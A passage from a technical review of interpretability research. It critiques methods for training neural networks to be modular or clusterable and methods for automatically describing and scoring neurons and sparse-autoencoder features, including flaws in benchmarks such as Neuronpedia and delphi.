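Without pruning, the penalty makes networks more clusterable in absolute terms but not in relative terms, although Filan and colleagues conclude that it does both with little loss of accuracy. The networks' n-cut fell by 1.09, but the n-cut of their shuffled versions fell by 1.90, so the networks ended up less clusterable than random arrangements of their own weights. The penalty apparently made the weights more uneven, which lowers the n-cut of almost any arrangement.

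With pruning, the networks improved relative to their shuffles, and the average gap grew from 0.32 to 0.80. But about 70 percent of the drop in n-cut also appeared in the shuffles. The error rate rose by more than half, from 6.6 to 10.4 percent.

Disconnected fragments could explain the rest. Three of them would bring the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to zero, whatever the remainder of the network looks like. Each would also count as a cluster that adds nothing to the n-cut. If three of the 12 clusters in the pruned networks without the penalty contributed nothing and the other nine were unchanged, the n-cut would fall from 7.11 to about 5.3, close to the 5.51 achieved with the penalty. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Cluster sizes would settle the question, but the published tables don't include them, and Filan and colleagues did not ablate the clusters to test whether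 they have separate functions.

### Starting from clustered weights

A method that needs less computation changes only the initial weights. Filan and colleagues randomly give each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiply weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About one pair in ten shares a tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1). They then train the network as usual, with no penalty.

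For perceptrons, the effect on n-cut is large. Each figure in the table averages five networks.

| Dataset | Pruned | N-cut, ordinary start | N-cut, tagged start | Shuffles, tagged start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 10.02 | 8.72 | 10.07 |
| MNIST | Yes | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 9.88 | 8.75 | 10.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 8.69 | 6.27 | 9.07 |

Every network with a tagged start had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffles, and its test accuracy was within about 0.1 percentage points of the ordinary networks' accuracy. These results look much better than those from the eigenvalue penalty, but the test cannot distinguish clusters that training formed from clusters that the researchers put there, because shuffling also destroys the tags.

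A rough calculation suggests that the tags are enough to explain the scores. Before any training, 46 percent of the edge weight between hidden layers connects neurons with the same tag, compared with 10 percent in an ordinary network. With typical initial weights, and with each input and output assigned to a random tag, about 68 percent of the whole network's edge weight would cross between tag groups. After training without pruning, the n-cut of 8.72 corresponds to 73 percent. (The comparison is inexact because the n-cut uses 12 clusters rather than ten.)

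Pruning strengthens the initial clustering because it removes the smallest weights, and weights between neurons with the same tag start out nearly eight times as large on average. If such a network were pruned immediately after initialization, between 77 and 87 percent of the surviving connections between hidden layers would link neurons with the same tag, depending on how the initial weights are distributed. Roughly a quarter of the network's edge weight would then cross between tag groups, compared with 48 percent in the trained and pruned MNIST networks, so by this estimate training weakened the initial clusters.

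The result still shows that these perceptrons can reach normal accuracy with fairly clustered weights, but not that they use the clusters for anything. Checking whether the final clusters match the original tags would measure the inheritance directly, and ablation would show whether the groups came to perform separate functions.

Tagging had much less effect on convolutional networks. Small ones trained on MNIST were all more clusterable than their shuffles before pruning, but only narrowly, at 10.53 against 10.66, and none were after pruning. None of the tagged VGG networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffles, with or without pruning. But Filan and colleagues used gentler multipliers for these networks, 0.8 and 2.8, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

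### Penalizing weights between modules

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, penalize the weights between modules directly. Their loss is

L = L_CE + λL_E

where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss and L_E is a penalty meant to increase the share of weight inside modules. They set λ to 20. Their main network is a small convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10. They train it for one pass through the data, use spectral clustering to divide one layer into four modules, and then train for ten more passes with the penalty. The share of weight inside modules reached 0.99, and they say that performance stayed similar to that of the original model.

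The 2024 formula, as printed, sums the signed weights, so positive and negative weights between modules could cancel. In their 2025 paper, Golechha and colleagues replaced it with C, which squares the weights to prevent this. They also extended the experiments to transformers. Two passes of further training raised Pythia-70m's C from 0.60 to 0.98 with two modules, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight.

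C can also be gamed by rescaling, though not in the same way as n-cut. Multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant leaves C unchanged, but rescaling individual neurons can change it. Suppose neuron a1 has a weight of 2 to b1 in its own module and no connection to b2 in the other, while a2 has a weight of 1 to each. C is then 5/6 (0.83). Multiplying a1's outgoing weight by 10 and dividing its incoming weights by 10 raises C to 0.998 without changing the connection between modules. The penalty on the convolutional network covers only one layer, so the weights feeding into that layer can compensate for such changes without affecting the penalty. Golechha and colleagues describe no safeguard like Filan and colleagues' fixed length.

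### Why the claim of specialization disappeared

The first version of the 2025 paper, from February, was titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*. Its abstract says the method can help train models that "learn different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". The latest version, from July, is titled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. Its abstract says that clustered models form smaller circuits but show no more task specialization than other models.

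The original evidence for specialization came from silencing either one module or all but one in networks trained on CIFAR-10, then measuring accuracy on each class. Individual modules did well on some classes and badly on others. The 2024 paper interprets the modules as nearly complete circuits for particular labels, but it doesn't include the same test on a network without modules.

The latest version includes this comparison. When the researchers divided ordinary networks into arbitrary groups of neurons and ablated them, the groups looked just as specialized on CIFAR-10. This isn't very surprising, because any quarter of a layer's neurons will favour some classes over others when only those neurons are active. The conclusion therefore changed because the researchers added a baseline, not because they failed to make the weights modular. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper the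 day after posting the revision.

The language model results add little evidence that modules specialize. Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions from several categories, showed no specialization by module and performed worse than the version without modular training. For GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on wiki text, the researchers silenced all but one module in a layer and checked whether the model could still predict the text. For 80 percent of samples, no single module was enough, and the modular model had much more difficulty than the ordinary one. If each module had specialized in some of the samples, one module should usually have been enough.

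Another GPT-2 result is hard to use because the paper explains it in two incompatible ways. The main text says that one or two modules can handle most samples in the modular model, compared with three or four in the ordinary model. The appendix treats the same numbers as counts of modules that fail, which reverses the finding.

Golechha and colleagues now conclude that their modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They suggest that C may operate at the wrong level of detail and that researchers may need a way to discover subtasks automatically instead of choosing them in advance. Csordás and colleagues' results suggest something similar, since they found functions separated among weights that pass through shared neurons.

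### Whether modularity makes circuits smaller

Golechha and colleagues kept their claim about circuit size in the revised paper. To find a circuit for each label, they repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to performance, then counted the remaining parameters. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had an average of 61 percent more parameters than the modular network's, with a range of 33 to 90 percent. On MNIST, they had an average of 38 percent more, with a range of 8 to 68 percent.

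These circuits could be smaller because the penalty had already removed many of the weights. Golechha and colleagues argue that this could not explain such a large difference, because the network's 1,024 connections between modules make up only 0.37 percent of its 271,424 parameters.

That argument doesn't work. A layer that connects 64 neurons to 64 others has 4,096 weights. With four equal modules, 1,024 of these are inside modules and 3,072 are between them, so the researchers seem to have counted the wrong group. More importantly, the total number of parameters is the wrong comparison, because every CIFAR-10 circuit contains less than 1 percent of the parameters, or fewer than about 2,700. The penalty therefore suppresses more weights (3,072) than any of the circuits contain.

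Training may still have reorganized the network into simpler circuits. A fair test would compare it with a network that had the same number of weights removed at random from the same layer. If that network's circuits were just as small, sparsity, not modularity, would explain their size. Repeating the comparison over several training runs would also help, since the 2025 paper reports the same CIFAR-10 circuit figures as the 2024 one.

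Golechha and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that modular networks are simpler. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and acts as a linear function within each. They argue that modularity greatly reduces the maximum number of regions, because the modules' counts add instead of multiplying. But when modules work side by side, each region of the whole network combines one region from every module, so the counts still multiply. Their claim that a modular layer can represent exponentially fewer nearly perpendicular directions has a similar problem, because it assumes that no concept is spread over more than one module. The argument does apply to a module studied alone, which has fewer regions and directions than the full layer. This helps only if the module can be understood alone, and the ablations provide little evidence that it can.

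### Penalizing long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, take a different approach, which they call brain-inspired modular training. In the brain, long connections cost energy and space, which may be one reason that neurons with related functions are close together. An artificial network has no such pressure, because its neurons have no positions. Liu and colleagues place each layer's neurons along a line and add a penalty of

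λ Σ d|w|

where *w* is the weight of a connection and *d* is its length. There is a similar term for biases. The length is a constant for the distance between layers plus *A* times the sideways distance between the two neurons. With *A* = 0, this is ordinary L1 regularization, and the neurons' positions don't matter. Larger values of *A* favour connections between nearby neurons.

Gradient descent can leave a neuron far from the neurons it is strongly connected to. About every 200 steps, the method therefore takes the most strongly connected neurons in each layer and swaps each one with the neuron in the same layer that reduces the penalty most, if any swap reduces it. A swap changes only the neurons' positions, so it doesn't change the network's function or its n-cut. It affects the graph later, as training adapts to the new positions.

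Rescaling is much less of a problem for this penalty than for n-cut. If the connections into a ReLU neuron cost *a* and those out of it cost *b*, rescaling changes the total to *ca* + *b*/*c*. This is lowest when the two costs are equal, and it grows without limit if *c* becomes very large or very small. There is a best scale, so a network cannot keep improving its score by making *c* more extreme. (Liu and colleagues' experiments with formulas use a smooth relative of ReLU, for which rescaling does change the function slightly.)

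The method makes structure visible when the task has clear parts. In one experiment, a network learned two formulas, one using only inputs x2 and x4 and the other only x1 and x3. The network split into two parallel modules, each connected only to its formula's inputs. Another network learned to combine permutations of four objects using only nine active embedding neurons. Such a permutation can be described by a 3 by 3 matrix, which also has nine entries.

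Training for clusterability lowers classification accuracy slightly, from 98.5 to 98.0 percent on MNIST. Among the formula tasks, error rose by about 28 percent on the two-part task and roughly eightfold and elevenfold on two others, where it was still small in absolute terms.

Modules that look separate may still depend on each other. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers modulo 59 (the remainder after division by 59). The trained network looks like a tree with three separate branches. Removing one branch reduces accuracy from 100 percent to 15, 29 or 34 percent, depending on the branch. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, but a three-way vote should usually survive the loss of one voter if the other two agree. It seems more likely that each branch provides partial evidence and the output adds it up. Either way, studying one branch alone would not reveal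 how the network gets the right answer.

The modules also vary between training runs. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the initial weights noticeably changed the final connections, and different random starts gave different numbers of branches. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not apply to another network that is equally accurate.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* also penalised long connections in its grid-world networks, and their modules came to control different moves. A length penalty may therefore help separate functions when the task divides into parts, as steering does, but it may produce modules that only look separate when the task does not divide, as in the addition network.

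### Testing whether shorter connections help find circuits

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether this kind of training helps an algorithm find circuits. The study compared five perceptrons trained on MNIST: one without regularization, one with L1 alone, one with L1 and the length penalty, one with L1 and swapping, and one with the full method. The L1-only network allows a comparison between networks that are modular and networks that are merely sparse.

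To find the circuit that detects circles, Nainani paired images of 3 with images of 8, and images of 5 with images of 6, because the second digit in each pair contains a closed loop that the first lacks. For each pair, the algorithm runs the network on both images, then copies one neuron's activation from the run on the image with the loop into the run on the other image. If the output moves closer to the output for the image with the loop, the neuron counts as relevant. The circuit consists of the *k* most relevant neurons in each layer.

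Nainani reports that models trained with the full method beat the others on circuit quality, search time, and sparsity. This is encouraging but limited evidence for modularity. Fixing *k* fixes the number of neurons in the circuit, so circuits can differ in size only by their number of edges. A network trained to have few connections will tend to have few edges between any chosen set of neurons, so the sparser circuits are partly a direct result of the penalty. In a small regression test, Liu and colleagues found that networks trained with the length penalty could lose more weights before their error rose than networks trained with L1 alone, and that swapping made little further difference.

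The reported confidence intervals come from resampling images 50 times, with one trained network for each method. They measure how much the results depend on the choice of images, but not how much the results would change if Nainani retrained the networks. With this method, tiny changes to the initial weights can produce quite different networks. The algorithm also may not have found a circle detector, because it could have chosen any neuron that helps distinguish a 3 from an 8, including one that responds to ink on the left side of the digit. Testing the chosen neurons on loops in other positions, or on shapes that aren't digits, would help separate these possibilities.

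## Scoring a neuron by how well a description predicts it

Researchers can test a description of a neuron, such as "circle detector", by using it to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron and then checking the predictions. Writing and testing descriptions by hand takes too long for a language model with hundreds of thousands of neurons or a sparse autoencoder with millions of features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated both steps. One language model writes a description of the neuron, and another uses it to predict when the neuron is active in other text. The explanation score measures how good those predictions are.

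### Writing the description

The first step is to run the model on a large collection of text and record where the neuron is active. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the 20 texts with the strongest activations and the activation on every token. GPT-4 then wrote a short description, such as "days of the week".

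In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted this procedure to SAE features and released their software as delphi. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote each description from 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. Short passages gave the model less text to process, but Paulo and colleagues expect poor descriptions for features that depend on a longer stretch of text.

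### Simulation

In the original test, called simulation, a language model reads the description and a passage and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, pooled over all the test passages:

r = Σ (aₛₜ − ā)(pₛₜ − p̄) / √[ Σ (aₛₜ − ā)² × Σ (pₛₜ − p̄)² ]

Here *aₛₜ* is the true activation on token *t* of passage *s*, *pₛₜ* is the predicted one, and *ā* and *p̄* are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 is perfect, and unrelated predictions score about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves *r* unchanged, so only their pattern matters, not their scale.

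As an example, take two neurons that both have the description "cats". One responds only to cats, and the other also responds to cars.

| | Her | kitten | and | cat | like | cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from "cats" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| True, cats only | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| True, cats and cars | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

For the first neuron, the predicted and true activations both average 2. The numerator is 48, and the two sums of squares are 56 and 48, so *r* is 48/√(56 × 48), or about 0.93. It is below 1 because the neuron responds more strongly to "cat" than to "kitten", but the predicted activation is no higher for "cat" than for "kitten".

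For the second neuron, the same predictions give 36/√(62 × 48), or about 0.66. If its activation on "cars" were 12 instead of 6, the score would be 0.31. With the original activation of 6, changing the description to "cats and cars" and predicting 6 for "cars" raises the score to 0.93, although the neuron still has two unrelated meanings. A missed meaning lowers the score only if it occurs in the test text. If the text did not include the word "cars", both neurons would score 0.92.

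Bills and colleagues also tried a causal version of the test. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model ran and measured how much the model's output changed. The score is 1 if the output stays the same, and 0 if it changes as much as it does when they replace every activation with the neuron's average. This test takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

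### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that use less compute and require only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model is given the description and several passages, and classifies whether each passage activates the feature, without having to identify the active token. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model classifies whether the marked tokens fit the description. For example, if the description is about positions in American football, the correct answer is yes for a passage with "tight end" marked and no for a passage about line coaches with "about" and "men" marked.

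Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheapest kind of simulation. That kind requires token probabilities that the providers of leading closed models don't offer. Without them, simulation would cost $18,700.

A common score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

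Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, as does accepting every passage. Suppose that half of the active passages for the neuron that responds to cats and cars are about cats and half are about cars. Given the description "cats", a flawless scorer would accept half of the active passages and reject all the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A description can therefore omit half of what a neuron responds to and still score well above chance.

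The three tests often disagree. Across 800 descriptions, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. The description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identifies the right kind of word, such as "is", but is too vague about the passages in which the feature is active. The description of another feature, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because simulation also required predicting which parts of the address the feature would be active on.

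Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. With so few descriptions, this is weak evidence that fuzzing is better than the other two, but it suggests that fuzzing and detection, which take less compute, are not much worse than simulation.

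### Strong activations or the whole range

A neuron may be active so rarely that a small random sample of text never activates it. Bills and colleagues therefore mostly scored descriptions on five passages with very strong activations and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows that overly broad descriptions can score well under this method.

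*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active for the three pets. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the description, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron.

| Description | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
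| Dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

A test that uses only strongly activating inputs measures recall, so for a neuron that responds to pets, the description "animal" scores as well as "pet". Adding random inputs helps only if some of them fit the description without activating the neuron. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to "2000" but is described as responding to "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of five random texts does is about 0.5 percent, so the mistake will almost never affect the score.

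Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. They used a language model to write sentences that fit each description, and searched a large body of text for sentences that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. This test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, while the original scores give more weight to strong activations. But the results show that even high-scoring descriptions do not reliably predict whether a neuron is active at all.

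Paulo and colleagues test each description on 100 passages where the feature is inactive and 100 where it is active, ten from each tenth of the activation range. They found that descriptions written from only the strongest activations were often too narrow. One such description, about buffers that separate or protect things, scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A description of the same feature written from the whole range also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.95 and 0.93.

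Sampling passages from the whole range can also hide a clear pattern. For another feature, the description based on the strongest passages was about food and leftovers, and it scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The description based on the whole range was vaguer, about words that come before or after prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above chance. On average, though, sampling from the whole range gave higher scores.

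### Choosing the inactive passages

Random passages where a feature is inactive are usually too easy to reject. EleutherAI, the research group behind delphi, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but a scorer using it will reject nearly all random passages because few of them contain "stop". A better test would include passages where "stop" follows other words. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such passages by searching for text that activates similar features.

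Another approach is to choose informative inputs and then correct for that choice. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, did this for neurons in image classifiers, with people judging whether each image fitted the description. They drew images more often if the neuron was strongly active and a model that takes little compute predicted that the concept was present. They then weighted the images to compensate, so an image with ten times the usual chance of selection counted one tenth as much. This method estimates the correlation over the whole dataset, and it needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. Without such a correction, mixing strong and random activations estimates the correlation for an artificial set of inputs.

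### Choosing the language models

The choice of language model affects both the description and the test. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists two descriptions for one feature of GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "phrases related to the name 'Random.'", while GPT-4o mini described it as references to the word "random" in publishing or media. If the feature also activates on "random" in other contexts, both descriptions are too narrow.

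Larger models generally write better descriptions, but Paulo and colleagues found little difference between those written by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human. Using a smaller model as the scorer lowered the scores even on the simpler tests. Replacing Llama with Claude as the scorer raised simulation scores but left the range of fuzzing and detection scores about the same. Comparing two sets of features therefore requires the same explainer and scorer for both.

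### Averaging over features

The score for a whole SAE is usually the plain average over a sample of its features, which can leave out rare features. In a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 30 percent of features in each layer were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15 percent were never active. A researcher who requires a minimum number of active passages will drop many of these, so the average describes only the more active features.

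A plain average also gives little weight to the few features that account for a disproportionate share of the activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each feature's share of the total activation on an input. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8 percent, but in a plain average over 10,000 features they would count for only 0.1 percent. They also found that the features with the largest shares were harder to interpret, so a plain average makes an SAE look more interpretable than it is on a typical input. Weighting by activation would correct this, although a feature's share of the activation may not match its influence on the output.

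### How SAEBench and Neuronpedia compute their scores

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares SAEs on eight measures, uses detection with GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the same method and describes it in detail. GPT-4o mini writes a description of a feature from 15 windows of 21 tokens, with tokens marked if their activation is above 1 percent of the maximum. It then receives 14 new windows without marks and lists those in which it predicts the feature is active. The feature's score is the share of the 14 windows it classifies correctly. The second paper scores an SAE by averaging over 100 features.

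Ten of the 14 windows are random, two have the strongest activations, and two are sampled in a way that favours strong activations. If a feature is rarely active, the ten random windows will probably all be inactive, so answering "none" every time would give an accuracy of 10/14, or 0.71, and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. An accuracy of 0.75 is then barely better than a useless description would get, while a balanced accuracy of 0.75 is halfway between chance and perfect.

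Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results have the opposite imbalance, with more active windows than inactive ones. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that a typical run on GPT-2 small has five inactive windows and 20 active ones, each 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation. A scorer that accepted every window would therefore get a plain accuracy of 0.8. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. Chen recomputed it from the stored answers for 500 features and found an average of 0.838, with 0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash as scorer and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B. However, a scorer could do as well without reading the descriptions.

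### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Early scores were low. Bills and colleagues produced descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 of these scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In layer 10, the average was 0.147, even though half of the test passages were chosen because they activated the neuron strongly. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

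Typical scores for SAE features are now well above chance:

| Source | Model | Test | Typical score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Fuzzing | 0.76 (median) | 0.5 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Detection | 0.74 (median) | 0.5 |
| Chen | GPT-2 small | Fuzzing | 0.84 (mean) | 0.5 |

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE features of the small model Pythia-160M on four collections of text. Average simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the collections. For detection, they reported the probability that an active passage ranks above an inactive one, which is 0.5 by chance. Those averages were between 0.66 and 0.69.

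These simulation scores are much higher than those from 2023, but the models, test passages and scorers all differ, so the increase doesn't measure progress in describing neurons. Paulo and colleagues compared neurons and SAE features more fairly by using the same tests for both. The SAE features scored significantly higher, even when the comparison included only the most active neurons on each token. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores generally rise as SAEs grow from 4,000 to 65,000 features.

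### What a low score can mean

An explanation score depends on both the neuron and the description. The same food feature scored 0.54 on detection with one description and 0.89 with another. Anyone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the feature was polysemantic.

A low score can also result from the test. In the web address example, the description was good enough for fuzzing but not detailed enough for simulation. Other features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because the text before such words has no simple common pattern. OpenAI adds that a neuron could represent a single concept that people have no word for.

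To find out how much the choice of neurons contributed to their low scores, Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions, or combinations of neurons, that would score well with the same kind of description and test. These directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The method could therefore describe some things in that layer well, which suggests that the neurons were part of the problem. But the search optimized the directions for the score, so some of the improvement may come from suiting the scorer rather than from finding clearer concepts.

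High scores are just as ambiguous, because a description like "cats and cars" can predict a polysemantic neuron well. Paulo and colleagues note that current scores don't account for a description's length. Judging whether a neuron is monosemantic would require looking for the best description available, then checking whether it names one concept or several unrelated ones. Failing to find a good short description, even after a long search, doesn't prove that none exists.

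### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron has several meanings, it makes sense to describe each one separately. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a series of language model agents. The first writes broad descriptions from text that strongly activates the neuron, and the second splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". A clustering step then groups similar conditions and keeps one from each group. Finally, an agent rewrites each remaining condition up to five times, proposing eight versions each time and keeping the one with the highest simulation score.

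The tests covered 200 neurons in each of four layers in three models. Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings in Llama 3.1 8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised average scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, to 0.39 to 0.52 in Llama, 0.55 to 0.66 in Gemma and 0.56 to 0.59 in Qwen. If the final scores come from the same text that was used to choose between versions, they will be somewhat too high.

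The number of meanings is only a rough measure of polysemanticity. For one Llama neuron, the final list has six descriptions, all about code. Three of them concern comments or the symbol "#", and two others concern faulty code and unfinished code, so the neuron probably has fewer than six unrelated meanings. The first draft also mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute", but the final descriptions do not. The method can therefore count one meaning several times and lose another. Liu, Miao and colleagues also chose the neurons that were active most often, which may have more meanings than most neurons.

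NeuronScope's scores are not comparable with those for a single description, because each of its descriptions is meant to predict activations only on text that matches its own meaning. In the cats and cars example, this means testing "cats" without the word "cars", which raises the score from 0.66 to 0.92. The main experiment compares the method with and without rewriting, so it doesn't show whether several descriptions predict a neuron better than one.

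A direct test would combine the descriptions into one prediction and score it on all kinds of text. Some researchers do something similar for image classifiers by describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In a study with human raters, Oikarinen and colleagues measured correlation over the whole range of activations and found that these weighted sums gave the best descriptions overall.

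## Checking what an explanation score depends on

An explanation score is meant to measure how well a description fits a neuron or feature, but a high score could also come from how researchers prepared the test passages, from patterns in text that even a network with random weights would reproduce, or from a lucky sample. To test for these, researchers change or remove one thing the score may depend on, such as the description or the model's training, and check whether the score falls.

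### Scoring without the description

In the fuzzing test, a scorer judges whether marked tokens fit a description. Chen removed the description from this test. On Neuronpedia's stored runs for GPT-2 small, a rule that only counts the marks, ignoring both the description and the text, gets a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for language models.

The rule works because Neuronpedia's software places marks differently in active and inactive passages. In an active passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the passage's maximum. Inactive passages offer no activations to go by, so the software marks the same number of tokens in each. It sets this number to the average count of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up, and that count includes tokens too weakly active to get a mark. Suppose a feature's activation is typically 10 on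 one token and 1 or 2 on its two neighbours. Each active passage then has one mark and each inactive passage has three, so counting is enough to answer every question. Across the stored runs, active passages average 1.9 marks and inactive ones 3.6. (The runs don't record the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with the same software.)

The rule has an unfair advantage, because Chen gives it the number of marks in inactive passages. A fairer version compares all the passages in a run and rejects those with the most marks. Chen came up with this version after seeing the data, then tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs from the larger model Gemma 2 2B, the difference was too uncertain to tell which scored higher.

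The current version of delphi has a similar flaw. In test passages that Chen built with its method, the 25th of 32 tokens was marked in every inactive passage but in only 4.3 percent of active ones. Classifying passages only by whether that token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. SAEBench avoids the problem because the passages in its detection test have no marks.

The language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the passages so that marks followed the same pattern in active and inactive passages, the counting rule fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001, so Llama must have been using the text. It still may not have needed the description, because the marked tokens in an active passage often form a meaningful word or phrase, while those in an inactive passage are arbitrary. Giving Llama the description of a different feature would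 test this.

Chen ran that kind of test for simulation. Neuronpedia's stored passages are poorly suited to it because 91 percent of the active ones have their strongest activation on the middle token. Predicting activation only there gives a correlation of 0.73 without using the description. Chen therefore cut new 64-token passages for 49 features, with the strongest activation at a random position, and added some random passages. On this new set, the middle-token prediction had a correlation of 0.003. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding averages were 0.194 and 0.019. Simulation can therefore measure something about the description, provided the position of the strongest activation isn't predictable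 without it.

### Finding the passage or finding the token

The simulation score pools tokens from all the passages, so a scorer can earn credit just by telling active passages from inactive ones. Chen separates this credit from the credit for finding the right tokens:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here *r_w* is the correlation between predicted and true activations after subtracting each passage's average from both, and *r_b* is the correlation between their passage averages. η² is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A prediction that gives every token in a passage the same value can score at most η.

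For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from Bills and colleagues' data, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Predictions based only on each passage's average activation could therefore have beaten GPT-4's. Jev scored 0.197 on the same neurons, but nearly three quarters of its lead over GPT-4 came from predicting differences between passages. On the new passages, however, 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331 came from predicting differences within passages.

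These findings make the level of a published score hard to interpret, but they don't show that published rankings are wrong. Paulo and colleagues reported a gap of 0.03 in fuzzing scores between two Gemma 2 9B SAEs of different sizes, and removing the cues in the marks changed the corresponding gap in Llama's scores by only 0.004. Jev also ranked the 49 features similarly on the stored and the new passages, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But Chen's test for harm to the rankings was not very sensitive. When Chen planted a middle-token cue in half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

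### Networks with random weights

A description can fit a feature perfectly even if the model learned nothing to produce it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of copies with random weights. For the first kind, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output. The third used the model's weights from before training. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

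For the largest model, the results for the trained network and its random copies overlapped. The random copies did relatively worse in the smallest models, which may be why earlier work by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers found that explanation scores did separate trained networks from random ones.

A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it still turns each token into a fairly consistent vector. In each of its three strongest passages, one feature from a random network was active only on the word "small". As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector every time a token appeared. No token then had a consistent representation, and explanation scores fell to near chance.

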